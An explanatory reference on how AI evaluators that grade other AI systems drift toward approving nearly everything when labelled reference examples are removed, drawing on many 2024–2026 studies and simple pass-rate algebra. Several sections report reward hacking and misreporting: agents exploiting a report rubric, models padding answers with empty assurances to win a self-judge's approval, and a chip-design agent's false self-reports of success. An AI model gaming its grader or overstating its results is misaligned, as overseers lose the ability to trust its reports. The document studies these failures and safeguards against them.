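# Evaluator drift without reference examples: why self-judging AI evaluators can come to approve nearly everything

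## What is an evolving evaluator, and what do reference examples do for it?

An evaluator is a language model, prompt, rubric, set of checks or program that grades the output of another AI system. Developers rely on evaluators because human graders are slow and expensive, and because AI systems now produce far more code and prose than people could read. Some systems also use the grades to improve themselves. They produce variants of their own code or instructions, grade the results, and keep the variants that score well. In a few of these systems, the evaluator also changes during the run. An evaluator is evolving if people or the system itself revise its prompt, rubric, checks, code or weights while it is in use.

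Revising an evaluator can improve it, but can also make it approve nearly everything. Developers usually guard against this by checking the evaluator's verdicts against anchors, which are reference examples with fixed labels from a human or an objective test. An evaluator is self-judging when it has no anchors and only the evaluator itself or the task agent (the system it grades) checks its verdicts.

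### Why a self-improving system needs an evaluator

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, sorts graders into three types. Code-based graders, such as test suites, are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer that has an unexpected form. Human experts are the gold standard and cost the most. Model-based graders, in which a language model reads the output and a rubric and then returns a score or a verdict, can handle open-ended work. But their verdicts vary from run to run, and Anthropic recommends calibrating them closely against human experts.

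*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, compared five ways of building a model-based grader on four benchmarks that experts had already graded. The simplest, a single rubric, did best. In several cases it matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost.

In a self-improving system, though, the evaluator does more than save labour. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that "better" has no meaning in such a system until an evaluator defines it. This is fairly easy for code, because the evaluator can run the tests and keep the version that passes more of them, but a scientific paper has no test suite.

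*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks exist for reviewing papers and grading proofs, because past papers have accept or reject decisions and past proofs have marks from human graders. There is no direct benchmark for writing papers or proofs, since new work has no such label. Developers can instead test an evaluator on old, labelled papers and then let it grade new ones. This ties the new grades to human judgment only indirectly, and the tie depends on the evaluator treating new work as it treated the old.

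Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, tests and other execution feedback, learned or prompted judges, and a model's own confidence. Among the systems they survey, those with more reliable signals have shown stronger self-improvement, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The signals available for writing, research and much professional work are near the bottom of the ranking, and these are the fields where a system has most reason to use a language-model evaluator.

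In a blog post on their work, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that a fixed evaluator eventually limits how much a search can improve its candidates. The search keeps whichever candidates score higher, so it can't choose between them once they all score about the same. This happened in their own long runs with a fixed evaluator and led them to build the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which evaluators evolve alongside task agents. They also concede that if the standard can change freely, scores can rise without improvement.

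### What can change in an evaluator

The prompt is the easiest part to revise. A developer may tell the evaluator to be stricter, or an optimiser may search for wording that brings the evaluator's grades closer to known grades. Neither guarantees an improvement. In the RAND comparison, automatic prompt optimisation often added noise or overfitted to synthetic validation data.

A rubric is the list of criteria inside or alongside the prompt. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, kept the model frozen and let an automated search rewrite only the rubric text. *SkillRubric* (2026) describes a system that alternately revises a rubric and the agent's own guidance, keeping one fixed while the other changes. If both changed at once, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from better work or a more lenient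 rubric.

Evaluators can also consist of many small checks. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Double Ratchet, a system in which a search assembles the evaluator from detectors that each look for one kind of defect. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), a language model writes evaluators as programs. Finally, developers can retrain the evaluator's weights. People can read a revised rubric or program and see what changed, which is much harder with weights.

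An evaluator can change without any decision by the people who use it, because many evaluators run on models that another company hosts and upgrades. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Such a shift is evaluator drift, a change over time in how an evaluator grades the same outputs. Drift can be an improvement, as when an evaluator learns to catch an error it used to miss.

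### Three uses of anchors

Developers use anchors in three ways, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

One use of anchors is as worked examples in the evaluator's prompt, where they show what counts as good and directly influence the verdict. According to *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), too many accepted examples sharply inflated the evaluator's acceptance rate, while an equal excess of rejected ones had little effect. *Codifying the Judge* instead gives the examples to the model that writes the evaluating program, to give it a sense of the data.

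Anchors can also serve as targets for training an evaluator or choosing between candidate versions. Quinn and colleagues used them this way with recorded runs of an AI agent in simulated customer service. They labeled each run a success or failure by checking the final database state, without human grading. Their search rewrote the rubric to agree with the labels on one set of runs and selected among candidates on another, where agreement rose from 0.654 to 0.769. They then froze the winning rubric and applied it to new runs. It passed 11.5% of the failed runs, compared with 17.3% for a generic rubric. That gap amounts to only three runs, and the difference in overall agreement was not statistically significant.

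A much simpler way to fit an evaluator is to rescale its scores to match human ratings. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested this and found it unreliable with fewer than about 40 rated items. Putting the same kind of human-rated items in the evaluator's prompt worked better.

The last use of reference examples is to audit the evaluator. A held-out anchor is one that neither the evaluator nor the process revising it ever sees. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a precise version for monitoring a deployed product. Developers draw a fixed set of human-labelled items before monitoring starts, exclude it from all other calibration, and have the current evaluator re-score items from it at regular intervals. The items and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the scores has to come from the evaluator rather than from a change in the product.

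To keep such a set clean, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises keeping expert-labelled cases out of the evaluator's development and putting related tasks and variants of one answer on the same side of the split. Otherwise a paraphrase of an audit item can leak into training. Iacob and colleagues use "held-out" for labelled data that determines which evaluator is promoted, but they also reserve a separate test split that plays no part in the search. Only the test split is a held-out anchor in the sense used here, because selection can overfit to any data it uses.

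Taking anchors away is therefore three different experiments:

- Without its demonstrations, an evaluator has a different prompt, and its verdicts may shift at once.
- Without a target, an evolving evaluator starts from whatever behaviour it already had, but no outside label now counts against a revision that makes it more lenient. (For a frozen evaluator this removal changes nothing.)
- Without the audit set, every verdict stays the same, and developers lose their means of noticing when the verdicts go wrong.

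In a study, "no anchors" may mean any of these, or that the system never had human labels.

"Anchor" has an unrelated meaning in benchmarks that compare AI models in pairs. To avoid testing every model against every other, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare each one with a single baseline model, which researchers call the anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 baselines and found that very strong and very weak models make poor anchors. This finding does not carry over to reference examples, because these anchors have no correct label attached.

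### What a pass rate measures

Suppose that an evaluator returns only "pass" or "fail", and that each output really is good or bad. Let q be the share of outputs that are good. The true pass rate, t, is the share of good outputs that the evaluator approves, and the false pass rate, f, is the share of bad outputs that it approves. The overall pass rate is then

P = q·t + (1 − q)·f

The first term counts good work that passes and the second counts bad work that passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using the vocabulary of medical testing, where t is the sensitivity and 1 − f is the specificity.

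A rearrangement is more revealing:

P = f + (t − f)·q

The quantity t − f is the evaluator's discrimination, also known as Youden's J. It determines how much the pass rate P changes when the share of good work changes. When discrimination is 1, P equals the share of good work, and when it is 0, P equals f whatever the agent does, so the verdict carries no information. An evaluator with discrimination at or near zero is vacuous. Lee and colleagues give the simple example of a judge that passes every response and therefore reports 100% accuracy for any system.

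If t and f are known, we can solve the formula for q, which gives q = (P − f)/(t − f). Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The estimate becomes unstable as t and f get closer, because the denominator approaches zero. Estimating t and f also requires labels. The log of a self-improving run records only P, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a deployed evaluator that reported no failures in a batch of conversations, and argues that such a result cannot bound the true failure rate without independent human data.

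An evaluator can have a high false pass rate even when nobody has revised it. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the models approved more than 96% of the good feedback, but most also approved over 75% of the bad. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was bad, so the judges could still look accurate overall. If half the work in a batch were bad, an evaluator with t = 0.96 and f = 0.75 would pass 85.5% of the batch. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier and were tested on one narrow task, so current evaluators may well be stricter.

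A false pass also does more harm than a false fail. Quinn and colleagues observe that a false fail wastes a retry, whereas a false pass certifies a broken agent. In a self-improving system, the search may then keep that agent and build on it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent produces good work half the time, and its evaluator approves 95% of the good work and 20% of the bad. Three quite different changes would each push the pass rate above 93%.

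| Situation | q | t | f | P | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.75 |
| The agent improves | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.935 | 0.75 |
| The evaluator drifts | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.985 | 0.03 |
| The agent's bad outputs change in kind | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.960 | −0.02 |

The pass rate can be high because the agent's work has improved, or because the evaluator has drifted and now approves nearly everything, even though the work is no better than before. In the bottom row, the evaluator hasn't changed. It would still reject 80% of the old bad outputs, but the agent now makes new kinds of mistakes that the evaluator misses, and f rises to 0.97 on those outputs only.

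Real evaluators also discriminate unevenly, as in that bottom row. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one unchanged judge grade biology answers from two small language models. The judge's discrimination was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. This shows that discrimination depends on whose work the evaluator is grading. Because the comparison is between two models, it does not show one agent moving into an evaluator's blind spot during a run.

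A pass rate near 100% under an unchanged evaluator is called saturation, and it can arise from real improvement or from a blind spot. Either way, the evaluator can no longer rank candidates. Anthropic's guide notes that any test at 100% can still reveal that an agent has got worse, but gives no signal for improvement. A team that sees only the pass rate cannot tell whether it needs a harder test, a repaired evaluator or fresh labels on the agent's latest work. The rest of this reference explains how to tell these three situations apart and how to prevent evaluator drift and blind spots from letting bad work through.

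## What happens when the reference examples are removed?

Few studies have removed the reference examples from a working system, and their results differ. In the Double Ratchet experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the evaluator became vacuous. In another study, a language model revised a rubric without labels until the rubric rejected nearly all good work. In several others, removing the examples did little harm. The results seem to depend largely on what else constrains the evaluator.

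### How Double Ratchet works

Double Ratchet is meant for fields that have no reliable metric. It runs one loop that evolves a metric and another that evolves skills, which are written guidance for the task agent. The metric loop has four parts.

1. A search combines its small drawback detectors into candidate metrics. It manages these candidates through an evolutionary lifecycle, from creation to retirement.
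2. The search trains the metric to agree with ten anchored items.
3. A consensus term also takes account of outputs that nobody has labelled.
4. A separate held-out anchor, which the metric loop never reads, serves as an audit.

With only ten anchors, perfect agreement may be luck. If each is labelled pass or fail, a metric that assigns labels at random will match all ten about once in 1,024 tries, and an automated search can easily try more combinations than that. The unlabelled outputs give the search more information, and the held-out anchor can reveal when a metric fits only those ten.

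The evolved metric then grades the task agent's work in the skill loop, where a developer would otherwise need ground truth. The same seven authors had published a loop of this kind two months earlier in *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which a frozen language model writes, uses and retires its own skills, with program tests as the grader. In each round, the model picks one skill or none for each task, attempts the task and labels its failures. When at least three failures share a pattern, it writes a skill to address it. The system retires a skill after 100 or more trials if failures exceed successes by at least a tenth of the trials. Over 100 rounds, the share of held-out programming problems that the model solved on the first attempt rose from about 26% to 58%.

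Nearly every step in that loop depends on the grades. If the grader approved everything, the agent would have no failures to learn from and no reason to retire a skill. It would stop improving, even though its recorded pass rate would be 100%.

Zhang and colleagues tested Double Ratchet on three kinds of work: short Python programs (the MBPP+ benchmark), database queries for business data (Spider 2.0-Snow), and reports with no reference version to compare against. They asked how much of the possible improvement the evolved metric could recover:

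retained gain = gain with the evolved metric ÷ gain with ground truth or the best available rubric

Both gains were measured on held-out tasks. The retained gain was between 88% and 110% across the three domains. A value above 100% means that the skills improved more with the evolved metric than with the signal it replaced, which can happen by chance or because the replaced signal was only a rubric. With its anchors in place, the system recovered most or all of the improvement it would have made with a much better-informed grader.

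### What the ablation removed

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones kept it safe. The metric collapsed into what they call a vacuous detector when they removed the anchor guards, but not when they removed the lifecycle.

Removing a set used only for auditing changes no verdicts, so the anchors removed in the ablation must have influenced which metrics the search kept. This fits how other researchers describe Double Ratchet. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Verify by Doing* that it selects its metrics with the anchored set, and Iacob and colleagues describe the metrics and skills as evolving under ground-truth guards. The ablation is therefore evidence about anchors used as targets or gates.

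It is less clear whether the vacuous drawback detector approved everything, by never finding a drawback, or rejected everything, by finding one in every output. Either behavior would give zero discrimination and fit the word "vacuous". Approval is perhaps the more natural reading, since an empty detector would find nothing wrong, but the result alone does not establish that the pass rate approached 100%.

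It is also easy to read too much into the lifecycle result, because a part that isn't needed to prevent collapse can still affect how much the agent learns. In *Ratchet*, for instance, retiring skills too quickly wiped out the whole gain, even though the program tests kept supplying correct grades.

Anchors did not prevent every failure. In the report-writing domain, the evolved skills exploited the rubric, raising its score without a matching improvement in the reports. An independent judge outside the loop caught the problem, and adding a single detector fixed it. A judge that took the task into account then preferred the evolved reports to the pre-evolution ones in 77% of decided pairs. That figure excludes ties, so the evolved reports may have won a smaller share of all pairs.

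This episode resembles the case where an agent starts producing a different kind of bad output, which gets past an evaluator that used to catch its mistakes. Ten fixed examples are unlikely to include a trick that the agent has not yet discovered. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend audits from outside the loop as well as anchors.

### When a chip-design agent trusts its own reports

A study of chip design shows how false approvals can enter a system's memory. Engineers control chip-design software with scripts. In *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (EDA stands for electronic design automation), Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes these scripts. The agent tests each script itself and reports whether it worked. A hidden test then determines whether it actually did.

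After a batch of tasks, the system replaces the agent's own report of success with the result of the hidden test, a step Liu and colleagues call ground-truth anchoring. It then distils the records into reusable advice and marks each entry as verified, unverified or a pitfall. The test is objective, and no human grades the scripts.

To isolate the effect of anchoring, they reran the distillation with and without it on the records of 24 tasks that the agent had failed. The system stored 37 entries with anchoring and 48 without. In 12 of the 24 tasks, the unanchored version stored at least one falsely verified entry because it relied on the agent's report.

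The agent had failed all 24 tasks, so accurate self-reports would have produced no such entries. An error in half the tasks is serious but well short of approving everything. The agent's way of judging itself also stayed the same throughout, so removing the anchors in this experiment provides no direct evidence about drift.

False entries could still accumulate. The system filters out a verified entry only after tracing at least two failures to it. Otherwise, the entry keeps its status unless it goes five rounds without confirmation. If the agent's own reports could count as confirmation, a false entry might last indefinitely. Liu and colleagues did not test this. Their replay counted entries, and they state that it does not compare the quality of the resulting agents.

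The complete system, with anchoring on, raised the success rate on 40 test tasks from 66.0% to 80.0% in two rounds. A third round lowered it to 75.5%, but the system had already rejected that round because success on a separate set of validation tasks had dropped. So correct labels on past work did not guarantee that each update would help.

### Revision without labels can also make an evaluator too strict

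An evaluator's verdicts can be uninformative without being lenient. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a language model repeatedly reviews a rubric without seeing any labels. They built 12 synthetic cloud-computing environments with planted security flaws and collected 108 reports on them, 36 correct and 72 flawed. A judge answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each report, and a report passed only if every answer was yes.

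The test began with two rubrics. One was written by hand. A model drafted the other and revised it once after seeing 36 reports with human-style pass or fail labels, which in this test were known by construction. A model then revised each rubric for four rounds under a general instruction to look for ambiguity, gaps and flaws that no check would catch. The second rubric is therefore a fairly clean case of reference examples being used as a target and then removed.

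The table gives one revision run from each starting point. Both runs used Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviser and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. The discrimination and overall pass rates follow from the published true and false pass rates.

| Rubric | True pass rate | False pass rate | Discrimination | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, at the start | 97.2% | 16.7% | 0.81 | 44% |
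| Hand-written, after four rounds | 5.6% | 1.4% | 0.04 | 3% |
| Taught with labels, at the start | 83.3% | 0% | 0.83 | 28% |
| Taught with labels, after four rounds | 80.6% | 15.3% | 0.65 | 37% |

The hand-written rubric became vacuous by rejecting almost everything. The reviser had added requirements that were not in the task, mainly that a report should recommend how to fix each problem, so correct reports without such advice failed. The size of the effect varied with other revisers. Claude Haiku 5.5 also lowered the true pass rate to 5.6%, but Sonnet lowered it only to 63.9%.

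The rubric taught with labels drifted towards leniency. The labels had led to the rubric including an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, which caught omissions the rubric's author had not foreseen. Opus deleted this question in nearly every environment, in one case calling it vague. As a result, the share of unforeseen omissions the rubric caught fell from 100% to 8.3% in the run shown, and to 25.0% in a second run. The rubric still caught all the flaws its author had planned for, so a test of only those flaws would have shown no change.

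Asgari and colleagues say that in both cases the rubric moved towards the reviser's own standard. Whether that makes the evaluator stricter or more lenient depends on where it starts. They found the same kind of drift, this time towards strictness, on two public datasets with human labels. After two rounds without labels, the pass rate fell from 78.4% to 58.8% for good summaries and from 71.4% to 48.2% for answers that were faithful to their sources.

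Tests written by the model itself did not reveal the problem. In another experiment, Asgari and colleagues started with a model-written rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports. The model wrote 72 test reports and assigned each a verdict, and the judge's verdicts matched on 71 or 72 of them in every round. Yet after three rounds the rubric still passed only 5.6% of correct reports, because the model had written its "good" examples to the same mistaken standard. One revision based on 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate for correct reports to more than 80%.

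These experiments removed labels, but no task agent learned from the verdicts. The reports stayed the same, and nothing favored rubrics that approved more of them. The instruction to look for gaps may also have encouraged stricter checks. The results therefore show that revision alone can destroy an evaluator's ability to tell good reports from bad ones, but not which way the pass rate would move in a self-improving system, where an agent also benefits from lenient grades.

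### Cases in which removing labels did little harm

Freezing the evaluator removes much of the risk of drift. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a model that writes its own checks, freezes them, and uses them to decide which of an agent's attempts to keep. Without any labels, the agent beat a plain version of itself on two benchmarks. Calibrating the checks with ten expert labels, the number Double Ratchet uses, improved results only slightly. The checks were conservative from the start, and they could not become more lenient because nobody revised them during use.

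Even a frozen evaluator can give much higher scores when it loses a reference. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) tested a grader of code changes that saw only the change and the task description, without a reference. Its scores bunched between 0.90 and 1.00, but it still ranked the agents correctly. This grader lost a reference from its input, which is different from losing labelled anchors that check its verdicts. The correct ranking also shows that an evaluator with scores near the maximum is not always vacuous, because small differences between scores can still carry information.

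Evolving evaluators have survived the removal of anchors as well. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains a model to write a new rubric for each group of responses. The training rewards the model for agreeing with ranked anchor responses and for writing items that separate the responses in the group. If v is the share of responses that satisfy an item and w is the weight of that item, the separation reward is

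R = Σ w·v(1 − v) / Σ w

An item contributes nothing if every response satisfies it (v = 1) or if none does. A rubric that approved everything would therefore get a reward of zero, while an item that splits the group in half gets the most. The formula's weakness is that swapping every yes and no leaves R unchanged, so it rewards a rubric for telling responses apart even if the rubric scores the worse ones higher. The ranked anchors provide the missing information about which responses are better.

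Removing the anchor reward lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks from 58.1% to 56.9%, while removing the separation reward lowered it to 52.7%. The same base model averaged 37.8% before training, so most of the improvement remained without the anchor reward. But all the versions trained on responses from the same task agent for the same number of steps. The test did not track an unanchored evaluator through repeated rounds in which the agent adapts to its grades.

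In *DUET*, Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026) let a task agent and its evaluator change in turn. Each round, the system revises either the agent's instructions or the evaluator's, using recent work and the evaluator's comments but no reference answers or quality labels. It normally uses a labelled validation set to decide when to stop and which versions to keep. When Gao and colleagues removed that set and ran a fixed number of rounds instead, performance was comparable. Human or benchmark labels had never been a training target, so the experiment removed labels only from selection and stopping. DUET also limits how much each revision can change and directs the reviser to check the evaluator's comments against the agent's files and actions.

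Lin and colleagues came closer to replacing the reference examples directly. They adapted the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which normally promotes evaluators according to their accuracy on labelled anchors, to use only observations from the task itself. On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office-workflow tasks, the adapted system completed 33.7% of tasks, compared with 22.3% for a single attempt by the base model. Using a fixed evaluator to choose the best of six attempts achieved 31.2%, so most of the gain over the base model did not require an evolving evaluator. A system that could use the benchmark's real scores during its search reached 42.6%.

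Task performance did not collapse, but Lin and colleagues' adaptation ran for only three rounds and started afresh on every task. An evaluator had little time to drift, and any leniency it acquired disappeared before the next task. The comparison also reports how often the agent succeeded, but not how many failed attempts the evaluator approved along the way. We therefore don't know what would happen to the same unanchored system over hundreds of rounds with a persistent evaluator. Double Ratchet's collapse doesn't settle that question either, because its metric consists of drawback detectors fitted to ten items. An evaluator made from a prompt or from retrained weights might fail more slowly, or in the other direction.

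## Why would an evaluator without reference examples come to approve everything?

Approving everything satisfies most of the goals that a system can measure without labels. It makes an evaluator perfectly consistent, raises the agent's score, and is even accurate when nearly all the work is good. Language models also tend to approve too much before anyone revises them. Experiments have shown several of these effects separately, mostly with small models on mathematics problems. Claims about how the effects combine in an evolving evaluator still rest largely on argument.

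### Ignoring the work makes an evaluator consistent

An evaluator that evolves without labels still needs some goal to guide its revisions. One option is consistency, meaning that the evaluator gives an output the same verdict each time it grades it. An evaluator that approves everything is always consistent, whereas a careful one will sometimes give borderline work two different verdicts.

Suppose that a search ranks candidate evaluators by

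score = a·(accuracy on anchors) + (1 − a)·(consistency on unlabelled outputs)

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the anchors. To use invented numbers, say that one candidate really can tell good work from bad, with an accuracy of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.8. Its score is 0.8 + 0.1a. A candidate that always passes has a consistency of 1, and its accuracy is simply the share of anchors that are good. With five good anchors and five bad ones it scores 1 − 0.5a, so the discriminating evaluator wins only if a is above 1/3. The table gives the same calculation for other sets of ten anchors, and for a candidate that always fails.

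| Anchors | Weight a needed to beat "always pass" | Weight a needed to beat "always fail" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 good, 5 bad | above 1/3 | above 1/3 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | above 2/3 | above 2/9 |
| 10 good | no weight is enough | above 2/11 |

With no anchors, a is zero and both useless evaluators win by 1 to 0.8. Adding ten examples of good work as anchors helps against "always fail" but not against "always pass", which labels all ten correctly and is also perfectly consistent. So a developer who collects only examples of excellent work is still not protected against an evaluator that approves everything.

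This arithmetic shows only that the danger exists. Double Ratchet combines anchors with a consensus term, and its metric became vacuous when Zhang and colleagues removed the anchor guards. That result fits the argument, but the ablation did not show that the consensus term was the cause.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Much better experimental evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model's weights change to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with itself. At each training step, the model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) attempted 16 mathematics problems 32 times each. The most common answer to each problem counted as correct, so attempts that gave it earned a reward of 1 and the others earned 0. The training used no human labels, and the researchers used answer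 keys only to measure the results.

At first this worked very well. Accuracy on held-out competition problems roughly doubled at its peak, and on two of the three training sets it matched the peak of a model trained on the true answers. On the third and hardest set, with about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped to its highest level at almost the same time, so anyone watching only the reward would have missed the collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

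If a model is rewarded when its attempts agree, it can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to everything. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Voting can therefore make a model more accurate if it is usually right, but reinforce its errors if it is usually wrong.

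In this experiment, the grading rule stayed the same, but the "correct" answers changed because they came from the current model. To test whether this mattered, Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the original model once and trained on those fixed answers instead. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. They had added no human labels, and some of the fixed answers were presumably wrong, but changes in the model during training no longer affected which answers counted as correct. They also found that having true answers for 1% of the problems was enough to choose a stopping point close to the peak.

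Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, a model can become consistent more easily than it can become correct. If so, self-agreement is least reliable on the problems where labels are hardest to get.

Later studies have found that the collapse depends on the model and the subject. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models under several kinds of poor reward, including rewards derived from a model's own outputs. Qwen models learned useful skills in mathematics and science, where they had extensive pretraining. Llama models tended to reach a high training reward quickly and then generalise poorly. A small Llama model that had failed was able to succeed after further pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on written-out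 reasoning before the reinforcement learning.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists several safeguards, such as intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. It adds that these safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the reward still comes from the model's own answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) said it was still unsettled when label-free training works.

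Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used an evaluator closer to a language-model judge than a majority vote is. Their model solved grade-school mathematics problems and then read its own solution along with the question "Is the answer correct?" The more probability it gave to "Yes", the higher the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the true answers.

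Rentschler and Roberts then trained for much longer. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. Averaging the verdicts of four different models produced the same collapse.

Giving the evaluator a few correct answers largely prevented the failure. When its prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. These problems helped keep accuracy stable because an empty assurance could not easily win approval when the evaluator could see the correct answer. This is some of the most direct evidence that missing labels can cause the failure, though the experiment added labels to a system that had none instead of removing them from one that did.

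The evaluator here shared its weights with the agent, so it was changing too. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, since using a frozen copy of the original model as the evaluator worked about as well in shorter runs. The agent had learned to produce text that its evaluator would approve, which is a different problem from an evaluator becoming more lenient towards the same text.

### Choosing evaluators by the agent's score

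A self-improving system might also keep a new evaluator because the agent's score went up. Suppose again that half the agent's work is good, and that the evaluator approves 95% of the good work and 20% of the bad, for a pass rate of 57.5%. The system tries two revisions, both of which still approve 95% of the good work. The first approves only 10% of the bad work, which lowers the pass rate to 52.5%. The second approves 30%, which raises it to 62.5%. If the system keeps whichever evaluator gives the higher score, it will keep the second, even though that one misses more errors.

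The pass-rate formula doesn't prevent this from happening again. The pass rate rises whenever the true pass rate t or the false pass rate f does, and it is highest when both are 1. Few developers would deliberately select revisions by pass rate, but it can happen by accident. A system may revise the agent and evaluator together and keep the pair if the score improves, or a developer may take a higher pass rate as a sign that the latest revision helped.

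This mechanism is a theoretical argument, and the closest experiment tested something slightly different. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), one Llama-3-8B model wrote responses, scored them out of 5, and then compared pairs of its own verdicts on the same response to decide which was more accurate. The researchers, from Meta and two US universities, trained the model for two rounds to produce more verdicts like the ones it preferred. The model had earlier learned from responses that people had ranked, but these two rounds used no human labels.

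The model chose the higher of two scores 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. The average score it gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7. Both averages were for responses from the original, unchanged model, so the rise was evaluator drift in the strict sense.

Here a lenient verdict survived because the model preferred it, and the agent's score played no part in the choice. But the experiment shows how quickly a mild preference for high scores can grow when nothing outside the model opposes it. It also shows that a lenient evaluator can still be informative. The model's agreement with GPT-4 about which response was better held steady on one test and improved on another, and its own responses got better over four rounds of training. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* still lists the drift as a limitation, because scores bunched near the maximum made it harder to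 separate responses.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make the general point that having language models evaluate one another's evaluations adds uncertainty unless human or task-based checks anchor the process. They did not test this.

### As the agent improves, approving everything becomes accurate

Anchors and other labels do not entirely remove the pressure towards approval. An evaluator that always passes is right about every good output and wrong about every bad one, so its accuracy is q, the share of good work. An evaluator with t = 0.95 and f = 0.20 has an accuracy of

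q·t + (1 − q)·(1 − f) = 0.95q + 0.80(1 − q)

The two evaluators are equally accurate when q, the share of the agent's work that is good, is about 0.94. Above that, the evaluator that never looks at the work is more accurate.

The same imbalance affects anyone who revises an evaluator by studying its mistakes. If 950 of 1,000 outputs are good, this evaluator would wrongly reject about 48 and wrongly approve 10. Nearly five in six of its mistakes would make it look too strict. A reviser who fixes the most common kind of mistake will make the evaluator more lenient, even though wrongful approvals may be more serious.

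The pass rate can also lead developers to loosen an evaluator. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect evaluator tends to overstate the accuracy of a weak agent and understate that of a strong one. In one of their examples, the evaluator approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If 95% of an agent's answers are correct, the pass rate is 87%. The evaluator's developers would have good reason to think it too harsh, and simply approving more answers would bring the pass rate closer to the agent's true accuracy.

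Jain and colleagues' test of feedback on students' programs had such an imbalance. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was bad, so a judge that approved everything would have been 92.5% accurate. A judge that approved 96% of the good feedback and rejected 25% of the bad, roughly the limits they report for most of their judges, would have been 90.7% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the bad feedback, the most of any judge, but approved only 83.8% of the good. At the same mix of good and bad, its accuracy would have been about 81.5%. Yet its discrimination was 0.37, compared with 0.21 for the more lenient judge, so choosing by accuracy would have meant choosing the judge that was worse at telling good feedback from bad.

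Jain and colleagues showed that the conditions for this kind of leniency occur in practice, but they did not let any evaluator evolve, so they did not observe one becoming lenient as a result. The effect would be strongest in a successful run, because improvement makes bad outputs rare.

### Language models already lean towards approval

An evolving evaluator starts with a bias toward approval. Jain and colleagues tested AI judges on feedback that human experts had labelled good or bad. Most of the judges approved nearly all the good feedback but also most of the bad, a pattern they call "agreeableness". Combining the judges by majority vote didn't help, since the majority rejected only 19.2% of the bad feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%.

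*Judging the Judges* (2024) offers a simple way to model such leniency. Suppose that a judge properly applies the criteria to a share c of the outputs. For the rest, it approves with a fixed probability d, whatever their quality. Then

t = c + (1 − c)·d

f = (1 − c)·d

and the discrimination, t − f, is just c. For a judge with t = 0.96 and f = 0.75, this gives c = 0.21 and d of about 0.95. It graded as though it had checked about a fifth of the feedback and approved 95% of the rest by default. The model describes the verdicts without explaining where the default comes from, but it suggests what would happen if revisions wore away the evaluator's ability to check. As c approaches zero, the pass rate approaches d.

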